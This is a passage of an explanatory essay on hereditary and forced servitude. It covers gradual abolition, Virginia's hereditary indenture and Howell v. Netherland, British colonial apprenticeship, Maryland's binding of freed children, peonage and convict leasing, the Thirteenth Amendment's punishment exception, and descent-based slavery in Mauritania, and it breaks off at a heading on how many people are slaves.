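New Jersey was still binding a new generation in 1846. That year the legislature's *An Act to Abolish Slavery* turned the remaining slaves into apprentices, who had to serve until their owner discharged them. Their future children were to be "absolutely free from their birth" and owe no service, but the act also required the overseers of the poor to bind out those children at the age of six and to give the parent's master first refusal. The Equal Justice Initiative's *New Jersey Orders Black Servitude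 for Life* calls the adults "apprentices for life". That phrase is not in the act, but it is a fair description because the act set no date for their release. Masters could now sell apprentices only with their written consent, which was an improvement on slavery. The 1860 census still listed eighteen of these apprentices.

### Were the laws worth their price?

Milestone Documents' *Pennsylvania* calls the state's 1780 act a brave and mostly successful attempt to dismantle slavery, but concedes that twenty-eight years of service was far too long and that masters profited too much. Much of the evidence supports this. Pennsylvania's slave population fell by almost three-quarters between 1810 and 1820, while the South's grew by about 30%. By stopping the supply of new slaves, such a law also reduced the number of people with a reason to defend slavery. New York's legislators withdrew their concessions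 to owners one by one, required masters in 1810 to teach bound children to read, and in 1817 set a date for freeing everyone. Pennsylvania's law survived an attempt to repeal or weaken it in 1781, partly because Black Pennsylvanians petitioned and protested.

Gigantino (2010), in *Slavery and Abolition in New Jersey, 1770-1857*, takes a much darker view and calls the children "slaves for a term". He argues that the Revolution strengthened slavery in New Jersey instead of leading white people there to abolish it. "Slaves for a term" seems accurate about daily life, because an owner could sell a bound girl's time and take all she earned, and a servant who died at twenty-seven had worked for someone else all her life. The phrase is less accurate about the law, because after *Miller v. Dwilling* a Pennsylvania servant, unlike a slave, could not pass her condition on to her children.

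It is harder to say whether anything faster was possible. Mount Vernon's *Gradual Abolition Act of 1780* notes that Massachusetts moved to immediate emancipation, with no terms of service, through three court cases between 1781 and 1783. But slaves were a small share of Massachusetts's population, whereas about one New Yorker in sixteen was a slave in 1790. Both houses of New York's legislature passed a gradual bill in 1785, but the Council of Revision, a body of the governor and senior judges, vetoed it, chiefly because it denied freed people the vote. The assembly could not override the veto. Although that bill failed over civil rights rather than owners' losses, New York's owners plausibly had enough votes to block a law that gave them nothing.

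That would justify a compromise, but not the one the legislators made. If owners had to receive something, the state could have paid them, as Britain later did. New York came closest to this with its boarding payments, but ended them within five years. The children's labour continued to compensate owners until 1827 and beyond, although the children had no vote and had never been anyone's property.

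## When were children bound to service for a term of years?

Lawmakers made children serve a master for a fixed number of years because of who their parents were. They did this both while slavery was growing, as in Virginia from 1691, and after abolishing it, as in Britain's colonies from 1834 and Maryland from 1864. The free-womb laws rested on the same idea, that a child nobody owned could still owe years of work.

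Other children served under a contract. In England, a father could arrange for a craftsman to teach his son a trade in return for the boy's work and sometimes a large fee. Parish officers could also place a poor child with a master without asking the parents. Cherneff (2024), in *Remembering In re Turner*, points out that both arrangements were called apprenticeship although they had little in common, and that forced service benefited from its association with respectable training. Pauper children were bound because their families could not support them, whereas in Virginia a child could be bound because of ancestry alone.

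### Hereditary indenture in Virginia

The General Assembly of Virginia's *An Act for Suppressing Outlying Slaves* (1691) required churchwardens (parish officers) to bind a child into service until the age of thirty if an English woman had the child outside marriage by a Black or mixed-race man. The mother owed a fine of fifteen pounds, and if she could not pay, the churchwardens sold her service for five years. Marrying the father would not have spared her punishment, because the act banished white people who married across racial lines.

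The child of a free white woman was free under Virginia's act of 1662. Legislators kept that rule but later bound the child to service until the age of thirty. They raised the age to thirty-one in 1705, in *An act concerning Servants and Slaves*, which Encyclopedia Virginia reprints. In 1723, a clause of *An Act directing the trial of Slaves, committing capital crimes*, also reprinted there, required a bound woman's children to serve her master until the same age. Most of a woman's childbearing years fell before thirty-one, so the clause covered most of the children she was likely to have.

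Maryland also bound some white women's children until age thirty-one. In a document in the Maryland State Archives, officials defended this as a kindness, arguing that it would be unreasonable to put such children on the same footing as Black people "in point of Servitude". Maryland also required service from white women who married Black men. The officials said that the act did not call this service slavery, although it might "haply Amount to Slavery in Effect".

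### Howell v. Netherland

Samuel Howell was born in Virginia in 1742, the third generation of his family in service. His grandmother was the child of a white woman and a Black man, and the churchwardens had bound her to service until age thirty-one. Howell and his mother were each born while their own mothers were serving. The grandmother's master then sold Howell to a man named Netherland, who claimed his work until 1773. Howell ran away in about 1766, apparently to find a lawyer, according to the Virginia Center for Digital History. By April 1770, the young Thomas Jefferson was his lawyer.

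In *Reports of Cases Determined in the General Court of Virginia*, Jefferson recorded his own argument, which began with the sale of the servant. The churchwardens chose a master they trusted to feed and clothe the child without punishing the child too harshly, and the master promised them he would do so. Jefferson said that a man can no more sell such a trust than he can sell his integrity. He thought these servants were more like apprentices than slaves, and a master could not sell an ordinary apprentice.

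Jefferson then argued that nobody could hold Howell at all. He said that all men are born free by the law of nature, and that "every one comes into the world with a right to his own person". Making the mother serve already violated that law, so it could hardly require her child to serve too. The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf had argued that a captive's child was born a slave because the mother owned nothing and had to feed the child at her master's expense, so the child owed him a debt. Jefferson replied that Pufendorf made an exception for service based on a contract, where the master's duty to maintain the servant includes her children. Howell's grandmother served under such a contract, made between her master and the churchwardens.

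Jefferson argued that because people are naturally free, only a statute could make each generation serve. He did not ask the judges to strike down any statute. The act of 1705 covered the grandmother, and the act of 1723 covered her child, but he could find none that covered a grandchild. He said that binding grandchildren was left to some future legislature, "if any shall be found wicked enough".

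Netherland's lawyer, George Wythe, was about to reply when the judges interrupted him and ruled for Netherland. Jefferson's report gives no reasons for the ruling, but the wording of the 1723 act may explain it. The act applied to "any female mullatto, or indian, by law obliged to serve" until thirty or thirty-one. By 1742 the act itself obliged Howell's mother to serve that long, so its wording seems to cover her child. Jefferson argued that the act covered only the children of women who were already bound when it passed, but nothing in the clause limits it that way. Lord Mansfield's 1772 rule that only positive law could support slavery would not have saved Howell if the judges thought a statute bound him.

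On this reading, the service could continue forever, as long as each daughter had a child before she turned thirty-one. Pennsylvania's judges rejected such a result in 1826 and freed Alfred Dwilling from a similar claim.

Jefferson's point about the sale was also harder to win than it looks, because Virginia's lawmakers already treated a servant's remaining years as something to sell. Under the 1705 act, a servant could complain to a justice of the peace about bad food or excessive beating. If the master ignored the court's order and the servant proved a second complaint, the court could have the servant sold at auction, and the master received the price after costs.

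Even these weak protections may not have covered children like Howell. In *Gwinn v. Bugg*, a 1769 Virginia case, a lawyer for the master questioned whether the rules on food and humane treatment applied to the children of mixed-race servants, because the children had no indentures. He added that a 1764 reform had not helped those already born. Three months after losing his case, Howell ran away again, this time with his brother Simon.

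### Apprenticeship in the British colonies

The *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* ended slavery in most British colonies on 1 August 1834 and made every registered slave aged six or over an "apprenticed labourer". Nobody signed an indenture, and the right to each apprentice's work went to whoever would have had it under slavery. Children as young as six thus owed service because they had been born to enslaved mothers.

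The act divided apprentices into three classes. Field workers on their owner's land were "praedial attached", and those who worked on other people's land were "praedial unattached". Both classes had to work without wages for up to 45 hours a week until 1 August 1840. The "non-praedial" class, which included domestic servants, had to serve until 1 August 1838, and the act set no weekly limit on their hours.

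Employers could no longer whip or imprison apprentices. Only special magistrates could punish them. These magistrates could order up to fifteen extra hours of work a week, but could not have women whipped. According to King's Collections' *The apprenticeship system*, Jamaica had about sixty of these magistrates for around half of all the slaves under British rule. The abolitionists Joseph Sturge and Thomas Harvey toured the islands and reported in *The West Indies in 1837* that some magistrates forced apprentices to do extra work for nothing. On some estates, mule boys and sugar boilers worked for six days and nights with only a few minutes' rest at a time.

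An employer could still sell an apprentice's remaining time or leave it in a will, as long as this did not separate close relatives. Apprentices could buy their own remaining time at an assessed price, even if the employer objected, much as slaves in Cuba could buy their freedom.

Discovering Bristol's *The end of slavery* explains that the apprenticeship was officially meant to teach former slaves how to be free, as an ordinary apprentice learns a trade. But six more years of cutting cane seem unlikely to have taught much to a woman who had already done it for twenty, and Antigua freed its slaves immediately, which worked well. *A Mighty Experiment* (Griffith-Hughes, 2003) also describes the period as something Britain awarded to planters, along with cash, for their lost property, which better explains the unpaid hours.

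### The children the planters did not get

Children under six became free at once, as did all children born later. But if a special magistrate found that a child under twelve had no adequate support, the act required him to bind the child until the age of twenty-one. He had to offer the child first to the person entitled to the mother's work. A baby bound in 1835 would have served until 1856, sixteen years after the last adults were due to go free.

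In a passage on the free children in *The West Indies in 1837*, Sturge and Harvey called this one of the most dangerous parts of the act and thought it could prolong slavery indefinitely. The wording supports their fear, because the clause covered the children of any "Female apprenticed Labourer", and a girl whom a magistrate bound under it became one herself. If she had a child at twenty and could not support it, the magistrate could bind that child too. Unlike Virginia's act, the clause required him to find real need each time.

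Parents defeated the scheme by refusing to let their children be bound to service. Planters in Barbados had expected them to agree, and when mothers refused, many planters turned the free children off their estates. According to The National Archives' *lick an lock up done wid*, the island's House of Assembly blamed the governor, Sir Lionel Smith, for encouraging the parents and so defeating "the benevolent intentions of the act". The refusal caused hardship. Sturge and Harvey calculated that mothers had only a day and a half each week to grow food for their children, and they believed that some infants died as a result. In Jamaica they eventually found free children working on an estate, which they said was the first case they had met.

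The historian Sheena Boa, whom The National Archives cites, says that because of this resistance, nearly all workers were free of indenture when apprenticeship ended. It ended in 1838 because colonial legislatures released field workers two years early, on the day domestic servants were due to go free. Barbados did so in *An Act for terminating the Apprenticeship of the Praedial Labourers*, which Slavery and Freedom Laws transcribes. The act also barred estates from evicting the workers before November, except for misconduct.

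### Maryland in 1864

Maryland's new constitution freed the state's slaves on 1 November 1864. Within days, former owners were taking freed children to the county orphans' courts (probate courts), where judges bound the children to them. According to one report, they brought children by the ox-cart load. Cherneff cites an estimate of 3,000 to 4,000 children in the first few weeks. Some historians put the eventual total near 10,000.

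The judges relied on an 1840 law about free Black children, which the constitution's drafters had left in force. It allowed a court to bind such a child to a white person if this seemed better for the child's "habits and comfort". The law exempted children whose parents could support them and keep them at work, but it did not require the court to summon the parents, a step that was required for white families. Former owners preferred strong teenagers, although they said they were protecting helpless children.

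Many parents objected. Jane Kamper's former owner told her she was free but he was keeping her children, and he locked them up. She got them out secretly and took them to Baltimore. Mary Dare wrote to her mother in December 1864 that her children were free because the new constitution banned involuntary servitude, which was what their masters were imposing.

Judges disagreed. In May 1865 Hugh Lennox Bond, of Baltimore's criminal court, released ten children. He held that the constitution had cancelled any law meant to break up free families, and that the rules for white apprentices could cover every child who really needed a master. That November, Maryland's highest court upheld the 1840 law in the case of Adeline Brown, who had been on trial for persuading an apprentice named George Brown, presumably her son, to run away from his master. Judge Weisel wrote for the court that careful provision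 for orphans and destitute children was not involuntary servitude. That reasoning might justify finding a home for an orphan, but it does not justify taking a child from a mother who can support it.

### In re Turner

Bond kept releasing children until the legislature took away his power over apprenticeships in March 1867. But a month earlier, Congress had given federal courts wider power to free people held in violation of federal law. Elizabeth Turner's parents used the new law that autumn.

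Elizabeth was eight when slavery ended, and two days later a court bound her to Philemon Hambleton, who had owned her and her mother. According to *In re Turner* (Circuit Court, D. Maryland), he was to teach her to be a house servant. He would pay a total of $37.50 for almost ten years' work, most of it to her mother. According to the indenture, her mother consented in court. In the petition for Elizabeth's release, her family said her mother had been ready and able to support her. Cherneff suspects that Hambleton was Elizabeth's father, though the evidence is mainly a census entry for a mixed-race girl about her age.

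Salmon Chase, the chief justice of the United States, heard the case in the circuit court. Hambleton came without a lawyer and said he wanted to keep the girl but not enough to spend money on it. Chase compared her indenture with those of white apprentices. Masters had to teach white children reading, writing and arithmetic, but Hambleton owed Elizabeth no education. He could transfer her to anyone in the county, which a white child's master could not do. The law also called his authority over her a "property and interest", a phrase it did not use for white apprentices.

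Chase freed her, holding that her apprenticeship was involuntary servitude, which the Thirteenth Amendment prohibited. He also held that even if it was not involuntary servitude, its terms violated the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which promised all citizens the same legal protection as white citizens. He applied the act even though her indenture predated it.

He said he had no time to explain his reasons, so it is unclear why he considered the service involuntary. If the reason was the lack of real consent, the ruling would also threaten the forced apprenticeship of poor white children. If it was the right to transfer her, a state could keep the system by removing that right. The ruling's second ground was clearer but narrower, because Maryland could have satisfied it by binding Black and white children on equal terms.

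The decision still had a large effect. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Chief Justice Salmon Portland Chase, In re Turner*, a federal judge who had recently refused to release another child reversed himself. The Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency for former slaves, sent both rulings to people holding apprentices. Its lawyers returned 110 children to their parents within a year, and the practice ended soon after. Those 110 were a small share of the thousands of children the courts had bound, though some masters may have released children after reading the rulings.

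### Protection or a disguised title?

In a protective apprenticeship, unlike ownership under another name, the child or a parent agrees to the arrangement, the master teaches something useful, and the same terms apply to all children. The child also has some way to leave, and the master cannot sell the child's remaining time.

| Test | Virginia, 1723 act | British colonies, 1834 | Maryland, 1864 |
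|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of child or parent | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed, though an indenture might record it |
| Teaching | None required | None required | Work skills, but no schooling |
| Same terms for all children | No, only for children of certain mixed-race or Native American women | No, only for former slaves | No, worse for Black children |
| Right to leave | Not until 30 or 31 | By paying for the remaining time | Not until the term ended |
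| Transferable | Yes, as Howell's sale showed | Yes, without separating close family | Yes, within the county |

All three fail most of these tests. The British clause on destitute children does somewhat better, because it required the employer to allow time for education and the magistrate to find that the child was in need. But it did not require a parent's consent.

The tests are not equally reliable. A master can invent consent or extract it with threats, as parents in Maryland complained, and lawmakers can give all poor children the same bad terms. A boy learning a trade could not leave either, although that matters less when his father has chosen the master. Transferability is the most revealing test because, as Jefferson argued, a person chosen to look after a child should not sell that responsibility to someone else. It is not conclusive, since Virginians also sold the time of white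 servants.

Lawmakers and judges often favored the mother's master or former master, though a court looking for the best home for a child would have had no reason to start with him. Virginia's act of 1723 gave him the child automatically, Parliament gave him first refusal, and Maryland's judges usually chose him. In 1865 and 1866 Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and North Carolina wrote a preference for the former owner into their apprenticeship laws.

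## How did forced labour continue in the United States after 1865?

The Thirteenth Amendment ended the legal ownership of people in the United States in December 1865, but it let states force convicted criminals to work. Southern states leased convicts to private companies for decades. They also made it a crime for indebted workers to quit. The amendment did not allow this, and the U.S. Supreme Court was still striking down such laws in 1944.

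The amendment's first section bans slavery and involuntary servitude in the United States and any place under its jurisdiction, "except as a punishment for crime whereof the party shall have been duly convicted". The second section lets Congress enforce the ban. According to *On the Fifth Anniversary of Juneteenth as a National Holiday* (Pareene, 2026), the drafters took the exception almost word for word from the Northwest Ordinance of 1787, which had banned slavery north of the Ohio River.

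In the *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873), the Supreme Court explained why the Thirteenth Amendment mentions servitude as well as slavery. Butchers in New Orleans had argued that a slaughterhouse monopoly violated the amendment. Justice Samuel Miller replied that it concerned personal servitude, since the word "involuntary" can "only apply to human beings". If the amendment had banned only slavery, he reasoned, former owners could have evaded it through long apprenticeships, as in the British West Indies, or by turning slaves into serfs attached to the plantation. He cited Maryland's binding of freed children as an example. He added that the amendment would also void Mexican peonage or Chinese coolie labour if either developed into slavery in the United States.

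It is less clear whether the exception lets a state make a convict a slave or only force him to work. *Abolition Day* (Butterfield and Wynn, 2026) describes it as an exception to the abolition of slavery, as campaigners against it usually do. Miller called it an exception "of servitude", which suggests the narrower reading. On either reading, it covers only the person convicted, so a state cannot use it to bind a convict's child.

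### The Black Codes

Southern legislatures began passing laws for freed people, known as the Black Codes, before the states had finished ratifying the Thirteenth Amendment. Mississippi's laws of November 1865 let freed people marry, sue and own personal property, but not rent land outside towns. Freed people needed written proof of a home or job by the following January. A worker who quit before the end of a contract without good cause lost the wages he had earned that year. Anyone could arrest him and bring him back for a reward of five dollars plus ten cents a mile, which the employer deducted from the worker's pay.

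A freed person without a job counted as a vagrant, and a court could fine them up to $50. If they did not pay within five days, the sheriff hired them out to whoever would pay the fine and court costs in return for the shortest period of work. A man who refused a planter's contract could therefore be forced to work for the same planter weeks later to pay off the fine.

Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of April 1866, passed over President Andrew Johnson's veto. The act gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts, sue, testify and own property, and made them subject to the same punishments. Its ban on unequal treatment did not cover harsh laws that did not mention race. Southern legislators kept passing vagrancy laws of this kind, and sheriffs enforced them mostly against Black people.

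### Peonage

Peonage is forced labour to work off a debt. Congress banned it in every state and territory on 2 March 1867, mainly because employers in New Mexico had long held debtors as servants. The act cancelled any law that enforced the "voluntary or involuntary" labour of peons, so an employer could not defend himself by showing that the worker had agreed to the arrangement.

*Clyatt v. United States* (1905) concerned Samuel Clyatt, who had gone from Georgia to Florida to seize two Black workers, Will Gordon and Mose Ridley, over a debt. His lawyers argued that Congress could not punish a private person for peonage when no state law had established it. Justice David Brewer wrote for the Supreme Court that the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude itself, whoever imposes it, as well as state laws that support it. He defined peonage as compulsory service based on debt. A worker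 who chose to work off a debt was not a peon, because he could leave and the employer could only sue him for damages. The court still overturned Clyatt's conviction, because he was charged with returning the men to peonage and the prosecutors had not shown that they had been peons before.

Employers could also use state law to force people to work. Alonzo Bailey agreed in December 1907 to work on an Alabama farm for a year at $12 a month. He received a $15 advance, to be repaid from his wages at $1.25 a month, and left after little more than a month. Alabama punished anyone who took such an advance intending to defraud the employer. Its courts had required proof of that intention, so in 1903 the legislature made quitting without repaying the advance sufficient evidence of fraud. Under the state's rules of evidence, Bailey could not testify about his intentions. A court fined him $30 and ordered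 136 days of hard labour if he did not pay the fine and costs.

In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), Justice Charles Evans Hughes reasoned that quitting a job while owing money does not prove fraud. Alabama's statute therefore punished a man for not working off a debt, even though the charge was fraud. The Thirteenth Amendment allows forced labour as punishment for crime, but Hughes wrote that a state "may not compel one man to labor for another in payment of a debt" by making his refusal a crime. Otherwise any legislature could have revived peonage by changing the state's criminal code.

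Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented. He argued that if a labour contract is fair, the state may encourage people to keep it, and that the threat of a criminal penalty differs only in degree from the threat of a lawsuit. Both threats do give a worker a reason to stay, but a farmhand with no savings has little to fear from a lawsuit, whereas the threat of jail can keep him in a job however badly his employer treats him.

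The criminal-surety laws also let an employer get a worker through the courts. When a court fined someone who could not pay, an employer could act as surety and pay the fine and costs. The convict then signed a contract to work for the employer until he had repaid the money. Breaking the contract was a new crime that carried another fine.

In *United States v. Reynolds* (1914), the convict was Ed Rivers, whom an Alabama court had fined $15 for petty theft, with costs of $43.75. J. A. Reynolds paid, and Rivers agreed to work for him at $6 a month:

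| | First conviction | Second conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Petty theft | Leaving Reynolds |
| Fine | $15.00 | $0.01 |
| Costs | $43.75 | $87.05 |
| Total to work off | $58.75 | $87.06 |
| Work owed at $6 a month | 9 months and 24 days | 14 months and 15 days |

Rivers left after about a month. He was then fined one cent, which led to him working for another surety, G. W. Broughton, for longer than he had originally owed Reynolds. Serving his first sentence at hard labour for the county would have taken a little over two months.

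Alabama's defenders said that this was punishment for crime. The court replied that once Reynolds had paid the fine, Rivers owed the state nothing and was working off a debt to Reynolds, on terms the two men had set, under threat of arrest. Justice William Day described such a convict as chained to "an ever-turning wheel of servitude". This time Holmes agreed with the majority. He thought that people in trouble would grasp at any immediate relief, and that the legislature must therefore have expected them to sign longer and longer contracts.

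States tried again despite these rulings. Florida's legislature re-enacted a presumption of fraud in 1919, eight years after *Bailey*. In 1943 a Florida court sentenced a labourer named Pollock to a $100 fine, or sixty days in jail, over a $5 advance. He had pleaded guilty, so the state argued that it had not needed the presumption. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), Justice Robert Jackson answered that the presumption's existence could have persuaded Pollock that a defence was hopeless. The Supreme Court struck down both the presumption and the offence as Florida had written it. Jackson added that a worker's usual defence against low pay or bad treatment is the right to change employers, and that an employer who can stop him leaving has no incentive to treat him better.

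### Convict leasing

States leased convicts to planters, railways and mining companies, which fed, housed and guarded them and took what they produced. Most were Black men, but states also leased women and children, and many of the prisoners had committed petty offences. Senator Jeff Merkley's office, which supports changing the Thirteenth Amendment, notes in *Abolition Amendment Summary* that some prisoners worked on the same plantations where they had been slaves.

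The terms of convict leases varied widely. In 1866 Alabama leased out its penitentiary for a token five dollars. In 1868 Mississippi paid the planter Edmund Richardson $18,000 a year to take its prisoners, and let him keep the profits. The same year Georgia charged a railway $2,500 for the labour of a hundred Black convicts for twelve months, and sixteen of them died.

Later convict leases brought in more. By the 1880s a coal and iron company was paying Tennessee about $101,000 a year, and historians estimate that leasing supplied roughly a tenth of state revenue there and in Alabama. The often-cited figure of 73% for Alabama in 1898 is hard to believe, since the state also collected taxes, and it may count only part of the state's income.

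A government that made money from prisoners had a reason to imprison more people. In 1876 Mississippi made the theft of a farm animal, or of other property worth $10 or more, a serious crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The state's convict population rose from 272 in 1874 to 1,072 at the end of 1877, and the new law probably accounts for much of the increase.

Convicts died at very high rates. In *Slavery by Another Name* (2008), the journalist Douglas Blackmon reports that nearly 20% of Alabama's leased prisoners died in the first two years, 35% in the third and nearly 45% in the fourth. In Mississippi, 126 of 735 Black state convicts died in 1882, or about 17%. Convicts were mostly young adults, so old age explains almost none of these deaths.

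Virginia's highest court considered the legal position of these prisoners in *Ruffin v. Commonwealth* (1871). Woody Ruffin, whom the state had hired out to work on a railway, killed a guard while trying to escape. The state tried him in Richmond, and he argued that Virginia's bill of rights entitled him to a jury from the county where the killing took place. The court replied that the bill of rights was for free men, and that a convicted felon was "for the time being the slave of the State". It could have settled the jury question without comparing him to a slave. The comparison was also limited, because the condition ended with the sentence and the railway did not own Ruffin. American courts have since abandoned the idea that prisoners have only the rights a state chooses to give them.

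States ended convict leasing one at a time. Mississippi stopped leasing state prisoners at the end of 1894. Tennessee's last lease expired in 1896, after free miners had repeatedly attacked the camps of convicts who were replacing them. Georgia stopped in 1909. Florida banned leasing by counties in 1923, the year after a guard at a lumber camp fatally beat Martin Tabert, a young white man from North Dakota whom a court had fined $25 for riding a train without a ticket. Alabama was the last to stop, in 1928. Many states instead put their convicts to work in chain gangs on public roads.

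### How leasing and peonage differed from ownership

Neither a lessee nor a creditor had title to the worker. Their rights compare with an owner's as follows:

| | Chattel slavery | Convict leasing | Peonage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | Birth or purchase | A criminal conviction | A debt |
| Length | Life | The sentence | Until the worker repaid, though new charges could prolong it |
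| What the holder could sell | The person | At most the rest of the lease | At most the debt |
| The worker's children | Slaves of the mother's owner | Free | Free |
| Holder's loss if the worker died | The person's market price | Any rent already paid, and work lost before a replacement came | The unpaid debt |

After 1865, employers of forced labourers no longer had a legal claim to their children. If a woman imprisoned in Georgia and put to work for a railway had a baby there, the railway did not own the child, who could be forced into the same labour only through a new conviction or debt. In practice, the laws fell on Black families generation after generation, and some states also bound freed children as apprentices, but a sheriff needed a new charge against each person.

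Some people at the time argued that convict leasing endangered workers' lives more than slavery had. In 1883 a southern delegate told a national conference on charities and prisons that before the war a master could afford to look after a good slave, but he said of convicts, "we don't own 'em. One dies, get another." Miller had made a similar point in 1873 about freed people in general. He thought they had lost the protection their former owners gave them "from motives both of interest and humanity".

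On financial grounds alone, a company that leased a convict had less reason to keep him alive than a slave owner had to keep an enslaved man alive. Suppose a doctor charges $20 and reduces a sick man's chance of dying from 15% to 10%. An owner who could sell the man for $1,000 would pay for the doctor, because the treatment saves him $50 on average. A railway that has paid the state $25 for a year of the man's work would not, because it saves at most $1.25 in rent, plus some profit if the state is slow to send someone else.

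The low cost of replacing prisoners affected how lessees treated them more than the lack of title did. Caribbean sugar planters had full title to their slaves, yet many worked them to death while the slave trade was supplying new captives. A state could also have made lessees pay heavily for each death, which would have given them an owner's reason to keep prisoners alive without giving them a right to sell anyone.

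The Mississippi figures also suggest that resale value was not the only factor. Only 2 of the state's 83 white convicts died in 1882, about 2%, although lessees did not own them either. Officials tended to send Black prisoners to the worst camps and keep white prisoners inside the penitentiary. Race therefore affected who faced the danger, and the lease gave camp operators little reason to reduce it.

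Even where owners had a financial reason to keep slaves healthy, this is a poor defence of slavery. That reason lasted only as long as the slave was worth something, which is presumably why Alabama passed a law requiring owners to care for slaves in old age. The resale price that gave an owner a reason to call a doctor also came from his power to keep a slave, and any children she had, for life.

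### The exception in 2026

The Thirteenth Amendment's exception for criminal punishment is still in the federal Constitution. Pareene cites a 2022 estimate that nearly 800,000 of the 1.2 million people in state and federal prisons work there, and counts nine states whose constitutions ban slavery without an exception. Rhode Island's has done so since 1842. The others removed their exceptions by popular vote: Colorado in 2018, Nebraska and Utah in 2020, Alabama, Oregon, Tennessee and Vermont in 2022, and Nevada in 2024.

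Voters do not always agree to ban involuntary servitude as a punishment. Central Florida Public Media's *States are voting to eradicate slavery under any terms* (2022) listed five states voting that year, and only Louisiana rejected its measure. The measure's sponsor had turned against it because he thought the final wording might allow more forced labour. In 2024 Californians rejected Proposition 6, which would have stopped prisons from imposing involuntary servitude as a punishment. The official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Prop 6*, had printed no argument against it because nobody submitted one.

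Changing a constitution's wording may do little by itself to end forced labour, as Colorado shows. The state's constitution now provides that there shall never be "either slavery or involuntary servitude" in the state, as Kiowa County Press reported in *Denver judge says Colorado prisons cannot punish incarcerated people refusing work*. Prisons still required prisoners to work and punished those who refused. Prisoners sued in 2022, and Judge Sarah Wallace ruled on 13 February 2026 that the prison system's policies amounted to involuntary servitude.

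The Denver District Court's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2026) describe how a prison punished Nadia Reed after she declined to work in its kitchen for two days in one month of 2019. The prison put her on restricted status for sixty days, and for the first thirty she spent twenty-three hours a day alone in her cell. The next year, she refused to stay for extra work after finishing a shift. Officers shackled and strip-searched her, and the prison gave her two disciplinary charges for that one refusal and isolated her for fourteen more days. The court found that both punishments followed the prison system's own policies.

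The ruling left prisons a good deal of power. *Judge Orders Colorado to Stop Throwing Prisoners in Solitary* (Covert, 2026) reports that Wallace barred prisons from punishing a refusal to work by confining someone to a cell for more than twenty-two hours a day for longer than two days, or three over a weekend. Prisons also may not threaten prisoners with isolation for refusing. But the Denver court had decided in October 2022, before the trial, that taking away phone calls, visits, television or earned time (credit towards an earlier release) was not servitude on its own.

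Earned time is the hardest of these to classify. A prisoner who loses it stays locked up longer for not working, and Alabama's law was unlawful in *Bailey* because of the threat of extra confinement. The state can distinguish the cases because Bailey was a free man, while a prisoner who loses earned time serves no more than the original sentence, but this does not weaken the pressure on the prisoner. Wallace accepted that losing the credit added to the coercion. She suspended her order for 28 days so that the state could appeal. In March, Covert reported that the corrections department was still deciding what to do and that it denied having forced anyone to work.

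Other state efforts have made less progress. A Texas proposal died in June 2025, according to BillTrack50's *TX HJR186* (2025). The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act proposing an amendment to Section 25 of the Constitution* (2025) is a similar proposal drafted for the 2026 session. Ballotpedia's *Voters will decide on 13 ballot measures* lists the state constitutional-rights questions for November 2026, none of which concerns the exception.

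In Congress, Senator Jeff Merkley and others introduced an amendment to remove the federal exception in 2021 and again in 2023. Neither Senate resolution got past committee referral, according to ProPublica's *S.J.RES.21* (2021) and Congress Docket's *S.J.Res. 33* (2023). In March 2026 a New Jersey senator proposed a resolution urging Congress to act. It also went to a committee, and FastDemocracy's *SR 91* (2026) records no vote. An amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the state legislatures, according to KBIA's *US lawmakers unveil anti-slavery constitutional amendment*. That means thirty-eight states, about four times as many as have banned slavery without exception in their own constitutions.

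## Why does slavery by descent persist where it is illegal?

In parts of Mauritania, Mali and Niger, families still hold people as slaves because their mothers were slaves. All three countries ban this, so no court should enforce a master's claim. Masters rely instead on customs about marriage and inheritance, on their control of land, and on officials who seldom prosecute. Researchers call the practice descent-based slavery, a term that also covers discrimination against free people because their ancestors were slaves.

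### Ownership that no state recognises

The Slavery Convention of 1926, a League of Nations treaty, defines slavery as the "status or condition" of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The United Nations' introduction to the treaty, *Slavery Convention*, notes that later agreements, including the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court, repeat this definition in substance.

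The definition of slavery covers a person's "status or condition", so it applies even where the law recognises no right to own people. If it required such a right, a country could have ended slavery on paper by repealing its slave laws. "Condition" refers to how someone lives, whatever their legal status, so a court can ask whether a master buys, lends, uses or bequeaths a person as an owner would. Australia's High Court read the definition this way in 2008, when it restored a Melbourne brothel owner's convictions for holding five Thai women as slaves, although Australian law did not recognise people as property.

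The Supplementary Convention of 1956 extended treaty law on slavery to practices that may fall short of it. These include debt bondage and serfdom, which the convention defines as the condition of a tenant who is bound by law, custom or agreement to live and work on someone else's land and cannot change that status. They also include giving a woman in marriage for payment when she has no right to refuse, and handing over a child for others to exploit. Governments promised to abolish all of these "progressively and as soon as possible", but the convention set no deadline.

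### How a child inherits the status

Jurists of the Maliki school of Islamic law, which predominates in the region, traditionally held that a slave woman's child belonged to her owner. If the owner was the father and acknowledged the child, the child was free. Virginia's act of 1662 had no such exception.

In Mauritania, most people born into slavery are Haratine, the descendants of slaves in the Arabic-speaking community. According to a London charity's evidence, summarised in the *Decision on the Communication Submitted by Minority Rights Group International and SOS-Esclaves* (2017) by the African Union's expert committee on children's rights (ACERWC), masters regard their slaves' children as property and can rent them out, lend them, give them away as wedding presents or leave them to their own heirs. Mauritanian masters do this without any document, whereas Samuel Marksberry used a deed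 to make a similar transfer in Virginia in 1773.

Custom also gives masters power over adults. A master may claim the right to approve a slave's marriage and to keep the bride's dowry. He may also claim a dead slave's property ahead of the slave's children. Human rights groups have reported that some Mauritanian judges accepted such inheritance claims from former masters. Families of slave descent often farm land that belongs to the master's lineage and hand over part of the harvest, so a family that rejects its status can lose its fields.

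A lack of identity documents makes it harder to leave slavery. According to the same evidence, a Mauritanian who applies for them has to give details of both parents, which children in slavery often do not know. Without an identity card, a child cannot stay in a state school past the age of ten.

Religious belief also helps slavery persist, because some masters and slaves think that only the master can free a slave, whatever laws parliament has passed. Many Muslim scholars reject this, but Le Calame's *Réparation de l’esclavage*, an opinion article in a Mauritanian newspaper, complains that legal manuals still used for teaching explain how to trade in slaves and divide them among heirs.

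### How many people are slaves?

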